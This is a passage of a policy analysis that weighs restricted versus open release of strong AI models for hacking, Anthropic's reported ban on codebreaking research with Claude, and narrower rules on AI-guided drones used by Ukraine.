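AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. On this view, restricted release and defence depend on each other, because the delay is wasted if nobody patches, and patching gets harder if attackers have the best models from the first day. Neither measure protects old routers whose makers have stopped issuing updates. Keeping strong models out of attackers' hands would matter most for these devices, but a delay of a few months is of little use because they will still be unpatched when it ends.

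### Tighter limits or wider access

People who want tighter limits can point out that holding back a harmless model is easier to undo than publishing a dangerous one. A government or developer can release the harmless model a month later, as happened in July, but a company can't recall weights it has published. AISI also notes that publishing weights is irreversible. The results from Moonshot also suggest that developers can't rely on filtering to make a strong coding model safe to publish, at least for hacking.

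The argument against limits is that they mostly bind people who obey them. Criminals can use an open model or a stolen account, while a hospital's security team waits for approval. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. An organisation can also run an open model privately, without sending its code to a company abroad. Foreign organisations have had another reason to prefer this since June 2026, when the US government showed that it could cut them off from an American model overnight. Export controls may therefore push some customers towards open models, which nobody can control.

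Restrictions by subject similarly hinder legitimate work. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced a ban on all customers using Claude for codebreaking research. The US National Security Agency had reportedly urged AI companies to limit such work. Cryptographers test a system's security by trying to break it, so the ban affects them as well as thieves. That may be reasonable while banks and governments replace vulnerable systems, but it becomes harder to justify once an open model can do the same work.

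The objection to controlling AI-enabled weapons is that a law-abiding state could give up something its enemy keeps. Ukraine relies on guided drones against a larger army, and a ban on all AI guidance would hurt it badly if Russia ignored the ban. Such fears can also lead states to leave treaties they have already joined. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

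The objection is weaker against narrower rules. Most of Ukraine's guided drones home in on something a pilot has selected, so they would remain lawful if a person had to choose each target. That rule would ban the AI that Ukraine has been testing in Crimea, which selects targets on its own, and Ukraine might be unwilling to give that up while Russian drones without radios are flying into its cities.
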